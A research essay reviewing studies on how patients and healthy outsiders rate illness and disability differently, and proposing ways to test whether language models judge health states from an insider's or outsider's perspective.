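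The researchers found that patients ranked their own disease higher than healthy people did, with no sign that patients used the scale differently in general. If patients merely used higher numbers, they would rate every condition higher, and their own disease would keep its place in the order. The difference in ratings was clear for diabetes. For lung disease it only just reached significance, on a test that counted only differences in the expected direction, though the difference in rank was clearer.

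This rules out a general shift in how patients use numbers, but a patient might still judge her own disease by a gentler standard than other conditions, which would raise its rank as well as its rating. The procedure makes this less likely, because participants saw all 25 conditions in the order of their ratings and could change them. Anyone who had judged diabetes by a gentler standard would have seen it ranked above infertility or a bad marriage.

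Other evidence counts against recalibration. Riis and colleagues report that in their group's earlier work, the gap was larger on scales with clearly defined points, where vague standards should matter less. Time trade-off answers are in years of life, which patients and healthy people presumably understand in the same way. Patients still value their own health more highly than the public does on this measure. Recalibration may add to the gap but is unlikely to be the main cause.

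### Thin descriptions and attention to loss

Outsiders know a condition mainly from the description researchers give them. In *Should patients have a greater role in valuing health states?*, Brazier, Akehurst and colleagues include errors in these descriptions among the causes of the gap between patients' and healthy people's ratings. Many studies describe health with the EQ-5D-5L, a questionnaire that covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression, each at one of five levels. The worst level of mobility is "I am unable to walk about". It doesn't mention whether the person has a good wheelchair, a job they can do sitting down or a family at home. Healthy people have to imagine these details, which patients know from their own lives.

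Missing detail probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The gap closed in Peeters and Stiggelbout's analysis when patients and the public judged the same text, but it stayed wide in the Michigan study, where both groups read the same description of dialysis. The patients could use their experience to fill in what the description left out, while the healthy volunteers had to imagine it and evidently imagined something much worse.

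In one account of what healthy people imagine, Kahneman (2008) argued that when sighted people say how many years of life they would give up, or what risk of death they would accept, to avoid being blind, their answers measure fear, presumably of going blind. *Considering Adaptation in Preference Elicitations* (Damschroder, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, 2005) describes a similar explanation, in which healthy people concentrate on the bad side of a condition's onset and forget that those who have it can adapt emotionally.

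Patients may make the same mistake in the other direction. The Michigan patients overestimated how happy they would have been with healthy kidneys. Riis and colleagues suggest that they were picturing the relief of being cured, which would fade, and mistook it for a healthy person's ordinary mood.

Focalism, in which outsiders think only about what the illness would change, could also affect their ratings. Riis and colleagues consider it a less plausible explanation than the failure to foresee adaptation, and cite two earlier studies by members of their group in support. Loewenstein and Ubel describe an exercise that also supports this view. After people recalled how their own feelings had faded, they gave life with paraplegia higher ratings.

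### Former patients

All these explanations suggest that experience should correct the outsider's error. Someone who has lived with a colostomy knows the details that a description leaves out and has had the chance to adapt. In *Misremembering colostomies?*, Smith, Sherriff and colleagues (2006) tested whether such people keep the insider's view after the colostomy is reversed. They surveyed 195 current and former colostomy patients, including 100 whose colostomy had been reversed and who had regained normal bowel function. They also surveyed 567 people from the general community over the internet.

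The former patients gave life with a colostomy much lower time trade-off values than the current patients did. Their values were close to those of the community sample. Smith, Sherriff and colleagues suggest that the former patients misremembered what their lives had been like. They may have reasoned that a colostomy must have made them miserable, and then "remembered" that it had.

The kidney patients made the same kind of mistake when they remembered life before their transplant as worse than they had reported at the time. Researchers could check these memories against the patients' own earlier answers, which Smith, Sherriff and colleagues could not do because they compared different people.

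The former patients' low values may also have been partly accurate. Their colostomies all turned out to be reversible, and *Happily Hopeless* found that people with reversible colostomies adapt less. Life with a colostomy may therefore have been worse for them than for the current patients, at least some of whom probably had permanent ones.

Either explanation makes it harder to say what insiders think. Former patients have lived through the condition, yet they answered this question as outsiders did. A researcher who combined former and current patients into one group would get an average between the two, and might conclude that experience makes little difference. The same problem affects the text a language model learns from. Someone who writes a memoir after recovering and someone who posts on a forum while still ill are both insiders, but they may judge the illness quite differently.

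### States for which the gap closes or reverses

The size of the gap depends on the condition, according to *Differences Between Patients' And General Population's Measures Of Quality Of Life* (2014), a notice from the health economics research society ISPOR. Most of the evidence supports this. The usual gap is clearest for physical conditions that change little from day to day. Loewenstein and Ubel note that people with paraplegia report moods fairly close to those of healthy people, and far better than healthy people imagine theirs would be with paraplegia.

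Elliott and Tsuchiya found that people who reported severe or extreme anxiety or depression valued avoiding these problems about as much as people who did not. The two groups were matched to be similar in age, sex, marital status and education. The data came from 802 British adults who chose between pairs of imaginary lives, each combining a state of health, described with the EQ-5D-5L, and a length of time before death. People with serious pain also valued freedom from pain no differently from their matches.

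Outsiders might judge mobility problems too harshly and depression about right, plausibly because paraplegia is easier to put out of one's mind, while people can hardly adapt to low mood without ceasing to be depressed. But one finding comes from reports of mood and the other from choices between lives, so the contrast is suggestive at best. Elliott and Tsuchiya also point out that most people have no serious health problems, so the groups they compared were small, and a real difference can easily go undetected in small groups.

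Earlier studies disagree. Jonker and colleagues (2017) found that for all five aspects of health, including anxiety and depression, people whose own health was at least as bad as the state they were judging rated it as less severe. Ogorevc and colleagues (2019) studied patients with advanced breast cancer or rheumatoid arthritis and found effects that varied across aspects of health.

Some comparisons find the opposite. The thyroid researchers describe a time trade-off study in which the public valued the same general health states more highly than patients with breast or bowel cancer did, and the gap grew as the states got worse. In another study they cite, survivors of breast cancer valued breast cancer states more highly than the public did. The first study asked patients about health in general and the second about their own disease, which may explain why the results differ. Cancer patients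 might have adapted to cancer but not to other health problems. This can't be a general rule, though, because the dialysis patients in *Sensitivity and perspective in the valuation of health status* valued hypothetical states more highly than students did.

The severity of the rater's own illness also affects ratings. Lacey, Fagerlin and colleagues (2006), in *It must be awful for them*, asked people with and without lung disease to rate a mild and a severe case of it. Those who were healthier than both cases rated the two as much more alike than other raters did. To a healthy person, both may simply look bad, while someone whose illness falls between them has reason to notice the difference. A healthy rater could therefore overestimate how bad the mild case is and underestimate how bad the severe one is.

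The other cases on the questionnaire also affected the ratings. Among both patients and healthy people, ratings of the mild and severe cases differed less when each person saw only one of them than when they saw it beside other cases that showed how serious lung disease can be. Two groups' ratings of severe lung disease are therefore comparable only if both groups saw the same set of cases.

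## How to tell which side a model takes

When insiders and outsiders have rated the same condition on the same scale, a model can rate it too, and a simple formula shows where its answer lies relative to theirs:

position score = (M − O) / (I − O)

M is the model's mean rating over repeated answers, O is the outsiders' mean, and I is the insiders' mean. A model that matches the outsiders on average scores 0, and one that matches the insiders scores 1. This isn't an established statistic, but to use it, an experimenter has to name both groups before claiming that a model agrees with either.

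For example, *Misremembering colostomies?* by Smith and colleagues reports how current patients and the public value life with a colostomy. The average time trade-off values were 0.84 for patients and 0.63 for the public, as listed by Jeong and Cairns (2016) in *Systematic review of health state utility values for economic evaluation*. A model that valued life with a colostomy at 0.67 would score (0.67 − 0.63) / (0.84 − 0.63) = 0.19, fairly close to the public. A model at 0.95 would score 1.52, and a model at 0.50 would score −0.62. Neither of these models takes a side, because 0.95 is above the patients' average and 0.50 is below the public's.

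People can have position scores too. The former patients in the same study averaged 0.64, which gives them a score of 0.05. So anyone using the formula has to state which group "insiders" refers to, such as current patients.

Jeong and Cairns list another pair of colostomy values, 0.915 and 0.804, from the standard gamble that Boyd and colleagues used. The 0.804 appears to come from rectal cancer patients who had radiotherapy and no colostomy, not from the public. A model that valued a colostomy at 0.82 would score 0.14 against this pair, like an outsider, and 0.90 against the time trade-off pair, like an insider. The scores differ because the two pairs come from different tasks and different groups of people.

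### When the two groups nearly agree

The score divides by the gap between insiders and outsiders, so it is unstable when the gap is small. In *Patient and general population values for luminal and perianal fistulising Crohn's disease*, 206 patients and 221 members of the public valued the same four descriptions. For severe inflammation of the gut, the public averaged 0.65 and patients 0.73, so a model at 0.69 would score 0.5. But people's answers varied so much that the true gap could plausibly be between about 0.02 and 0.14. If the public's mean is right, the model's true score could be anywhere from 0.3 to nearly 2.

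For mild inflammation, the public averaged 0.88 and patients 0.87. A model at 0.90 would score −2 and a model at 0.85 would score 3, although their ratings differ by only 0.05. When the description also included a fistula, a painful channel that opens near the anus, both groups averaged 0.80, so there are no separate sides to take and the formula divides by zero.

Severe states are probably better for a test. *Influence of response shift and disposition on patient-reported outcomes* mentions signs that the gap between patients and the public is larger for worse health states. The Crohn's results fit this, since clear gaps appeared only for the two severe descriptions.

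### Four questions that sound alike

An experimenter also has to decide what to ask. These four questions about a colostomy could get different answers from the same model:

| What the question asks for | Example | Human answers to compare |
|---|---|---|
| What insiders report | How do people with a colostomy rate their quality of life? | Patients' ratings of their own lives, and outsiders' guesses at them |
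| A judgment | How good is life with a colostomy, from 0 to 100? | Both groups' ratings of the same description |
| An answer in character | You have had a colostomy for three years. How good is your life? | Patients' ratings of their own lives, and healthy people's ratings when they imagine being patients |
| A choice | Would you choose ten years with a colostomy or eight in full health? | Both groups' choices between the same two lives |

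The question about what insiders report has a correct answer, which researchers can look up. A model could answer it correctly and still give the public's answer when asked how good life with a colostomy is, just as a surgeon may know that most of her patients get on well and still dread having the operation herself. A score near 1 on the reporting question therefore shows that a model can state roughly what patients report, but not that it uses this information when asked for a judgment.

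A persona prompt tells a model to answer as a particular kind of person, such as a patient. The model may respond with what an outsider would write when pretending to be a patient, rather than with an insider's view. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, found that when models answered as a person with impaired vision, their answers often resembled other people's imitations more than what people with impaired vision wrote themselves.

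A model's choices may also differ from its ratings. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) had models rate how it would feel to win or lose small sums of money, and choose between a gamble and a certain outcome with the same sums. Most models rated gains more strongly than equal losses, but this difference largely disappeared in their choices. Their ratings also didn't reliably explain their choices better than the amounts of money did. If the same holds for health, a model might rate a disability as patients do but give up as many years of life to avoid it as the public would.

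For a choice question, M, O and I can be the percentages who pick the life with the condition. *Preferences for treatment outcomes in rectal cancer* provides suitable human data. It gave choices between treatments to 269 patients with a stoma (an opening such as a colostomy), 372 patients without one and 204 people without cancer, and the groups' preferences differed significantly. But asking a model to choose is different from asking it to predict a patient's choice. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues asked GPT-4 to predict patients' choices, so their result concerns what the model can infer about patients.

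### Models that only look like insiders

Insiders usually rate their condition as less bad than outsiders do, so a model that rates everything too favourably will tend to match insiders' ratings, even if it isn't judging from their perspective. Models may well have this bias. In Marks and Vollberg's experiment, Gemini 3 Flash rated large gains at the top of the scale, but losses of the same size only about halfway to the bottom. People in the human study whose design the experiment followed rated gains and losses about equally strongly. Losing £12 is very different from losing one's sight, though, so the bias may not extend to serious conditions.

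Jeong and Cairns list values for seven states of bowel cancer, from a study that put time trade-offs to patients with the disease and to members of the public. Suppose a model simply takes the public's value for each state and adds 0.10:

| State | Patients | Public | Cheerful model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remission | 0.83 | 0.82 | 10 |
| Chemotherapy, no nerve damage | 0.61 | 0.60 | 10 |
| Chemotherapy, mild nerve damage | 0.61 | 0.51 | 1.0 |
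| Chemotherapy, moderate nerve damage | 0.53 | 0.46 | 1.4 |
| Chemotherapy, severe nerve damage | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.7 |
| Cancer has spread, stable | 0.40 | 0.51 | −0.9 |
| Cancer has spread, growing | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.6 |

The two scores of 10 are meaningless because the gaps are tiny. On four of the other five states, the model scores roughly as a patient would. Only the score for stable cancer that has spread distinguishes it from a patient, because there the patients' value is lower than the public's. But the table may have those two values the wrong way round, since Jeong and Cairns write in their text that patients gave higher values than the public to cancer that had spread. If the values are swapped, the cheerful model would score 0.9 there as well, and nothing in the data would distinguish it from a model that judges as patients do.

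A test therefore needs several conditions that insiders reliably rate as worse than outsiders do. Such conditions seem to exist. Baron, Asch and colleagues (2003), in *Effect of Assessment Method on the Discrepancy between Judgments of Health Disorders*, found that the gap between people with and without a disorder varied in direction as well as size. With enough conditions of both kinds, a researcher can separate cheerfulness from agreement by fitting a line through all of them:

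M − O = a + b × (I − O)

Here a is how much higher the model rates everything, whatever the insiders think, and b is how closely its differences from the outsiders follow the insiders' differences from them. The cheerful model has a = 0.10 and b = 0, while a model that matches insiders exactly has a = 0 and b = 1. Conditions on which the two groups agree have no meaningful position score, but they help to estimate a, because rating them above both groups reflects only a general tendency to rate high. Because O appears on both sides of the equation, chance errors in it pull b towards 1 and make the model look more like an insider. Splitting the outsiders into two random halves and using one half on each side avoids this.

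A model might also answer as a doctor would. The specialists in Boyd and colleagues' study valued a colostomy much as patients who had one did, so a model trained mainly on medical writing could score near 1 on that condition. Knowing a patient may have a similar effect. In the Crohn's survey, members of the public with an affected relative or acquaintance gave values 0.111 higher than others did, more than the gap between patients and the public on either severe state. This is weak evidence, because only nine of the 221 knew such a person.

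Doctors sometimes disagree with patients, and these disagreements can help tell the two influences apart. Jeong and Cairns report a standard gamble study of recurrent rectal cancer in which health professionals valued the state with pain and complications at 0.50 and patients at 0.78. A model that values that state near 0.78 is unlikely to be answering as those professionals did.

Recitation is harder to deal with. A model that has read the famous findings about dialysis, paraplegia and colostomies can repeat that patients are happier than people expect. That would correctly answer a question about what insiders report, but it would reveal little about how the model judges less famous conditions. Real conditions that few people have written about make a better test, because the model's judgments can be compared with those of people who have lived with them. Invented conditions appear in no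 training text, but they have no insiders to compare the model with. *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar test, which gave models fabricated research about, among other things, having a dinosaur companion, and tracked how their predictions of life satisfaction changed.

### What averages and settings conceal

Every position score so far compares means, which can hide how widely people's answers vary. In the Crohn's survey, 30% of patients would not give up any time to be rid of severe inflammation, compared with 10% of the public. These refusals spread out the patients' answers, so their mean was 0.73 but their median, the middle answer, was 0.90. The public's median was 0.70. A model that always answered 0.73 would score 1 on the means because it matches the patients' mean, but 0.15 on the medians because its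 answer is well below the typical patient's.

It also isn't clear why about a quarter of the patients refused to give up any years of life, which meant valuing every state they saw, including severe inflammation with fistulas, as equal to full health. Some may have felt that way about the states, and others may have objected to trading away years of life. A model without that objection could answer the time trade-off differently from patients even if it agreed with them about how bad the disease is.

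Models may also vary less than people do. Wang and colleagues argue that training encourages this, because it rewards a model for producing the likelier answer and so discourages a wide range of acceptable ones. A model's answers could also be split between the two sides. If it gave the public's 0.63 half the time and the patients' 0.84 the other half, it would score 0.5 on the colostomy question, as if it held a view midway between them, though every answer matched one group's. The experimenter therefore has to look at the whole spread of answers before interpreting the mean.

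A model's ratings can depend heavily on how the questions are presented. Marks and Vollberg tested two models in three settings. When each sum of money came in a separate prompt, the models rated a loss ten times as large only about one and a half times as strongly. When they saw all the sums in one list, they rated it roughly seven to ten times as strongly. Ratings fell in between when the models saw one sum at a time along with their own earlier answers. Lacey and colleagues found that people's ratings of lung disease also depended on which other cases they saw. If patients rated 25 conditions side by side and a model rated each one alone, the model might bunch them all together near the bad end, and its score would reflect the procedure.

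Small differences in the question also matter. Baron and colleagues found that people expected to be less affected by a disorder than others would be. Outsiders may therefore answer "How bad would this be for you?" and "How bad would this be for someone?" differently, and a model trained on what outsiders write could reproduce the difference. When the same study asked people to rate separate aspects of life with a disorder, the gap between those who had it and those who didn't grew, if anything, although researchers had expected it to narrow.

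### An adequate test

A search found no published study in which insiders, outsiders and a model all rated the gravity of the same conditions on the same scale. One may still exist, because the search did not cover research on disability weights (the numbers that global health statistics use for the severity of diseases) or life-event scales (which rank events such as divorce by how stressful they are).

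The closest study found is about recognizing emotions. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, asked 123 people in the United States to mark the emotions expressed in 729 of their own social media posts. Other people and five language models then marked the same posts. On a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1 that treated the writers' labels as correct, the models scored 0.40, readers who shared the writer's age group, gender and race scored 0.32, and other readers scored 0.28. For grief and sadness, however, the readers who resembled the writer did about as well as the models or better.

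Li and colleagues' readers were outsiders only in that they hadn't written the posts. A reader of a post about a bereavement may have been bereaved too, and spotting grief in a post is different from judging how bad the death was for the writer. But the design would suit a study of gravity if it used conditions instead of posts, with people living with each condition in place of the writers and people who had never had it in place of the readers.

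Such a study would need severe conditions that outsiders rate as clearly worse than insiders do, some conditions that insiders rate as worse, and some on which both groups agree. The insiders should be people who have the condition now, and the study should record how long they have had it. Former patients, doctors and relatives would each form a separate group. All the groups and the model would see the same descriptions in the same order and answer on the same scale.

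The test should include little-known conditions as well as famous ones. Crohn's disease might work, since 69% of the public sample in the Hungarian survey had never heard of it, but that survey's results are online, so models may have been trained on them. It is safest to collect new human ratings and test the models before publishing the ratings. A model that scores near 1 on paraplegia and near 0 on an obscure bowel disorder is likely reciting published findings.

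The experimenter would ask the model each of the four kinds of question in a fresh conversation, so that its answer to one couldn't influence its answer to another. Asking each question many times and in several wordings would show how much the score depends on phrasing and chance. The experimenter should report the raw means beside every score, because a score of 0.5 means very little when the gap is only 0.02.

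Finally, the test needs both a base model, which has been through pretraining only, and the post-trained version that developers make from it. Without the base model, a researcher can't tell whether a chatbot's answer comes from pretraining or from the later training in how to reply. Marks and Vollberg tested one base model, Llama 3.1 405B, and it also rated gains more strongly than losses, giving a £5 win about 41 and a £5 loss about −32. This suggests that post-training isn't the only source of this tendency. Marks and Vollberg call the result preliminary, and they didn't test the post-trained version of the same model.

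Base models are hard to question because they continue a text rather than answer it. Of 4,800 attempts, 174 produced no usable rating, and in another 191 the model repeated the sum of money from the question as its rating. In a time trade-off, it might copy the "ten years" from the question, which would look like a wish to give up every remaining year. The base and post-trained versions should also receive the same prompt, one that both can complete. Otherwise a difference between their scores could come from the prompt instead of the training.

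## When models predict what people report about their own lives

Several studies have made part of the comparison needed for an adequate test. Researchers gave a model facts about a real person, or something the person had written or said, and asked it to predict how that person had rated their own life, feelings or symptoms. Those ratings are the insiders' answers. In three of the studies, but not the two largest, other people made the same predictions, so the model can also be compared with outside observers.

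### Predicting life satisfaction from a profile

Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being—But Not Equally Everywhere*, used the World Values Survey, in which people around the world answer the same questions. They randomly selected 1,000 respondents from each of 64 countries, all interviewed between 2017 and 2022. They wrote a profile of each person that listed dozens of facts, such as age, education, employment, income, health, country and how much freedom the person felt they had. They then asked four models how satisfied "this person" was with their life. The models were therefore predicting another person's answer, whereas with a persona prompt they would have answered as that person.

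| Source of the ratings | Release of the model | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | | 7.01 | 2.28 |
| GPT-4o mini | July 2024 | 6.93 | 1.27 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | November 2024 | 7.34 | 1.36 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2024 | 6.95 | 1.07 |
| Gemma 3 27B | March 2025 | 6.00 | 1.19 |

GPT-4o mini and Llama missed a respondent's rating by 1.57 points on average, Gemma by 1.80, and Claude by an amount between those figures. A linear regression, which adds up a fixed effect for each fact in the profile, missed by 1.37. The regression had an advantage, because the researchers fitted it to the answers of 80% of the respondents before testing it on the rest, while the models saw no examples. Still, the models did not do very well. Guessing 7 for everybody would miss by about 1.8 points, if the answers roughly follow a bell curve. Gemma was hardly more accurate than that,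 partly because it guessed a full point too low on average. Respondents answered on a scale from 1 to 10, but the researchers asked the models for a number from 0 to 10.

The errors were largest for people who rated their lives at 4 or below. The models' predictions clustered around 6 or 7, so predictions for these people must mostly have been too high. The regression had the same weakness, and some of it is unavoidable. Two people with identical profiles can give very different ratings, but a forecast based on the profile will be the same for both. Even the best possible forecast therefore varies less than the actual ratings, so the small standard deviations in the table are not in themselves a mistake.

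To find the models' real mistakes, Pataranutaporn and colleagues ran the same regression five times, once on the respondents' answers and once on each model's predictions. Each regression estimates how much satisfaction changes with one fact, such as being unemployed rather than working full-time, when the other facts stay the same. If a model had given every profile the average satisfaction of the people who fit it, its regression would have shown the same effects as the respondents' regression.

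Unemployed people and people in poor health were less satisfied than others, but all four models overestimated both gaps. The researchers plot these effects without printing the numbers, so it is hard to say by how much. The models also underestimated the gaps in satisfaction between the poorest and the richest, and between people who felt they had little freedom and people who felt they had a lot, both of which are large in people's own answers. All the models except Claude predicted that satisfaction rises steeply with education, but it barely rises among people with similar incomes, jobs and marriages.

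### Whether this is an outsider's error

The models' extra penalties for illness and unemployment are in the direction one would expect from an outsider. The healthy volunteers in Michigan estimated the loss of happiness from dialysis at about twice what the patients did. The models may have learned an outsider's view from what healthy, employed people write about being ill or out of work, but there are several reasons to be cautious about this explanation.

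The larger penalty for unemployment may not mean that the models predicted lower life ratings for unemployed people than those people reported. Unemployed people usually have lower incomes and may feel less free, and the models gave too little weight to both. Suppose, with invented numbers, that unemployed respondents rate their lives 1.0 point below employed ones, with 0.6 of the gap due to lower income and less freedom and 0.4 to unemployment itself. A model that attributes 0.2 to income and freedom and 0.8 to unemployment predicts the total correctly but doubles the penalty for unemployment. Pataranutaporn and colleagues compare only the separate effects, so the models may have predicted ratings that were too low for unemployed people, or may only have attributed too much of the gap to unemployment itself.

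The models underestimated how much poverty and lack of freedom hurt. If they judged all misfortunes as healthy people judge illness, they should have overestimated both. GPT-4o mini's and Llama's averages were very close to the respondents', and Claude's was higher, so the models didn't take a gloomy view of life in general.

People in Ethiopia, Iraq and Zimbabwe were much less satisfied than the models predicted, while people in Mexico, Colombia and Peru were more satisfied. After allowing for differences in income, health and other factors, the researchers found that satisfaction in different countries ranged from 2.1 points below the US level to 1.0 above it. The models' predictions typically stayed within half a point of the US level, and Llama's within 0.2, although every profile included the person's country.

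The errors tended to be larger in poorer countries where fewer people use the internet. Pataranutaporn and colleagues take this as a sign that the models learned mainly from text written in rich countries. If they are right, the models overestimated satisfaction in places like Ethiopia because they lacked accounts from people living in poor countries. Satisfaction rises more steeply with income in less developed countries, but all four models predicted nearly the same slope everywhere, which supports this explanation. The larger errors in poorer countries are weaker evidence than they seem, though, because the models did worst on people with low satisfaction, wherever they lived, and some of the poorest countries have many such people. That alone could make the errors larger there.

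The biggest obstacle to calculating a position score is that nobody showed the profiles to people and asked them to guess, so the outsiders' mean is unknown. The models would match outsiders if human guessers exaggerated the effects of illness and unemployment as much as the models did, but would lie halfway between outsiders and insiders if human guessers exaggerated twice as much.

People might judge the effect of unemployment more accurately from a profile that mentions it among dozens of other facts than when a researcher asks them to imagine losing their job. Focalism, one of the main explanations of why people overrate the effect of an event, depends on the question drawing attention to that event, and such a profile doesn't single out any one fact.

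Finally, the survey includes only one interview with each person. It shows that people in poor health are less satisfied, but not how far their satisfaction fell when they became ill or whether it later recovered. Some people may rate their health as poor because they are unhappy. The outsiders in the studies of break-ups and tenure misjudged how an event affects a person over time, while the four models misjudged which people are dissatisfied. These errors may or may not have the same cause.

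### Unicorn voices and dinosaur companions

Pataranutaporn and colleagues suspected that the models were relying on which words tend to appear together. Public writing often presents education as success and unemployment as disaster, so a model might attach large effects to those words whatever the surveys show. To test this, they made up facts that the models could not have read about.

In one of their four scenarios, the two invented facts were that a person listens to unicorn voices daily and that a person has a dinosaur companion. OpenAI's o3 model wrote fake research papers reporting that one of these raises life satisfaction by 0.3 standard deviations and the other lowers it by the same amount. The researchers put the papers into the prompt, then asked each model to predict the life satisfaction of people from the survey, adding one strange fact to each profile. The added fact was either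 one of the two in the papers or one of five others that the papers didn't mention, such as befriending creatures that speak riddles or keeping an ancient dragon as a pet. The researchers used a program that measures text similarity to arrange these five as a gradual path between the original two.

GPT-4o mini's and Gemma's predictions changed smoothly along the path, from higher satisfaction at one end to lower at the other. If the models had learned only what the papers reported, their predictions should have changed for the two facts in the papers but not for the five in between. Llama's predictions changed less, and more erratically. Claude's showed the same tendency but never differed significantly from its predictions without the papers. When the researchers swapped which fact was good and which was bad, the slope reversed in all four models. Fake papers on unrelated inventions produced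 no slope.

The experiment shows that some models extend what they have read to similar cases. Pataranutaporn and colleagues also conclude that the models follow surface similarity rather than the concepts behind the words, but this seems too strong, because a dragon resembles a dinosaur in meaning as well as in wording. A sensible person whose only evidence was a study of dinosaur companions would probably also lower their estimate for dragon owners. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would have needed phrases that look alike but mean different things, such as "a woman who lost her sight" and "a woman who lost her sightseeing ticket".

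The models also read the fake papers in the prompt, and pretraining may not work in the same way. If it does, a model that has read little about an obscure bowel disorder might base its estimate of the disorder's gravity on better-known illnesses with similar descriptions. The many sentences expressing fear of "going blind" could also affect a model's estimate of "being blind", because the two phrases are so close in wording. People make the same mistake when they picture the onset of a condition instead of life with it, though a model could make it without picturing anything.

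### Supplying one fact

Pataranutaporn and colleagues tested whether they could correct Claude 3.5 Haiku's predictions of life satisfaction by supplying knowledge it might lack. After adjusting for people's circumstances, they had found that the model predicted satisfaction in Ethiopia, Kenya, Nigeria and Zimbabwe to be as high as in the United States or higher. They added a sentence to the prompt telling the model that people in sub-Saharan Africa tend to report lower life satisfaction than people in many other regions. Then they repeated the predictions for these four countries and ten others, with 1,000 people from each.

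Claude's predictions for all four African countries fell significantly below those for the United States. They were substantially more accurate than before, but still too high. Predictions also shifted for countries that the sentence didn't mention, including the five in Latin America. Early evidence suggested that Claude also changed how much weight it gave to personal facts such as income and health, although the sentence was only about regional averages.

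One could try the same with illness by telling a model that people with long-standing disabilities usually rate their lives higher than others expect. The African result suggests that the model's predicted ratings would rise, though probably not by the right amount, and that they might rise even for conditions where patients are as unhappy as outsiders think. The result would also be hard to interpret, because a model that gives the patients' answer after reading a summary of their answers has followed an instruction. Its estimate before the hint is more informative.

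### Reading people's own accounts

A survey profile contains only the facts a researcher chose to record. People's own words also show how they see their situation, so someone who reads them is in some ways less of an outsider.

Li and colleagues tested models from late 2023 and the first half of 2024 (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet). The models beat human readers on F1, an accuracy score that combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of a reader's labels that the writer had also chosen, and recall is the share of the writer's labels that the reader found. The models and the readers who resembled the writer had the same precision, 0.38, but the models had higher recall, 0.50 compared with 0.29.

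When a model marked an emotion, it was right no more often than a person who shared the writer's background. It missed fewer emotions because it marked more of them. For grief and sadness, which matter most to a study of gravity, the models did no better overall than human readers. Telling the models the writer's age, gender and race improved their labels only slightly. The models agreed with one another more than human readers did, but their agreement is not evidence of accuracy, since they were often wrong about what the writer felt.

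Emotion labels record what someone felt, but not how bad the event was. *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of GPT-4 in Annotating Emotion Appraisal Ratings* (Ruder, Uusberg and Sirts, 2025) comes closer to measuring that. The study used 1,200 short descriptions of emotional events, each written by a person who had lived through the event. The writers had also rated 21 statements about the event from 1 to 5, such as whether it was unpleasant. These ratings describe their appraisals, or their views of what the event meant for them. Five other people had read each description and guessed the writer's ratings, and Ruder and colleagues had the June 2023 version of GPT-4 do the same. The model's ratings can therefore be compared with both the writer's and the outside readers'.

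| Statement | GPT-4's error | Human readers' error |
|---|---|---|
| The event was unpleasant | 1.20 | 1.33 |
| Dealing with it took a great deal of energy | 1.40 | 1.61 |
| I accepted that I would easily live with the consequences | 1.65 | 1.84 |
| Average of all 21 statements | 1.45 | 1.57 |

The errors are root mean squared errors, which count large misses more heavily than small ones. GPT-4's ratings were slightly closer to the writers' than a typical reader's were on all 21 statements. The statement about living with the consequences was the hardest to predict, both for GPT-4 and for the readers. It is also the statement closest to adaptation, so this is what one would expect if readers don't foresee how people come to terms with events. But Ruder and colleagues report only the size of the errors, not their direction. The readers and GPT-4 may each have overestimated or underestimated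 how hard people would find it to live with the consequences. Comparing the average ratings of the writers, the readers and GPT-4 would show which, at least for the bad events among the 1,200.

When the researchers took the most common of five answers for each event, the readers seemed to become more accurate than GPT-4. The readers' error fell to 0.99 and GPT-4's to 1.12. GPT-4's improvement is hard to explain. When the researchers gave it the same descriptions five times, two sets of its answers typically differed by only 0.61. Averaging out all of that variation would lower its error from 1.45 to only about 1.38. It is probably safer to rely on the comparison of single answers, in which GPT-4 and the readers were about equally far from the writers' own answers.

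GPT-4 and the readers both had little information to work with. About 800 of the descriptions were no more than 100 characters long, or roughly one sentence. Both made smaller errors as the descriptions got longer, up to about 400 or 500 characters. Some of what looks like an outsider's misjudgment may therefore be due to how little the descriptions said.

*A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models for PTSD Severity Estimation* (Kaliosis, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) used longer accounts, from 1,437 people who had worked in the rescue and recovery after the 2001 attack on the World Trade Center. Each person sat alone in a room and answered questions on a screen about their life and the effect of the attack. They spoke for about seven and a half minutes on average. Each also filled in a checklist of 17 symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), which gives a total from 17 to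 85. Eleven models estimated these totals from the transcripts.

Two graduate students in clinical psychology did the same for 187 of the transcripts, after practising on 70 others for which they learned the true totals. Their estimates had a correlation of 0.44 with the patients' own totals. Llama 3.1 70B, from July 2024, reached 0.53, and GPT-5, from August 2025, reached 0.59. The students agreed with each other about how ill the patients were much more closely than they agreed with the patients, scoring 0.96 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement, though they had discussed their differences after every 50 transcripts.

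A correlation shows how closely a model's ranking of people matches the ranking by their own totals, and it would be just as high if the model added 20 points to everybody. The level of the scores also matters when judging gravity. When Llama 3.1 estimated the total directly, its estimates were off by 11.0 points on average. Kaliosis and colleagues then told the model that most people score between 17 and 30, and that it should give higher scores only on clear evidence. The error dropped to 7.8, while the correlation hardly changed, from 0.443 to 0.452. Because the hint discouraged high scores, Llama had probably been rating people as more ill than they rated themselves.

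That would again match how outsiders judge, but it might also come from unfamiliarity with how people use this checklist. To study the direction of the errors, the researchers had three trained students judge whether the severity Llama inferred from what a patient had said was too high, too low or about right. The students agreed barely more than by chance, so the researchers dropped the question.

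The patients' totals are also an incomplete measure of their illness. GPT-5's estimates helped predict a patient's symptoms at the next visit, about a year later, even after the researchers controlled for the patient's current total. The improvement was small (a partial correlation of 0.13), but it means that a model's estimate can differ from an insider's rating and still contain real information.

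### Training on recorded lives

All these models had learned about illness and loss mainly from what people choose to write. Most people who fall ill never write about it, and those who do may not be typical. A survey that follows the same people for decades records their illnesses and their own ratings before and after, whether or not they write about the experience.

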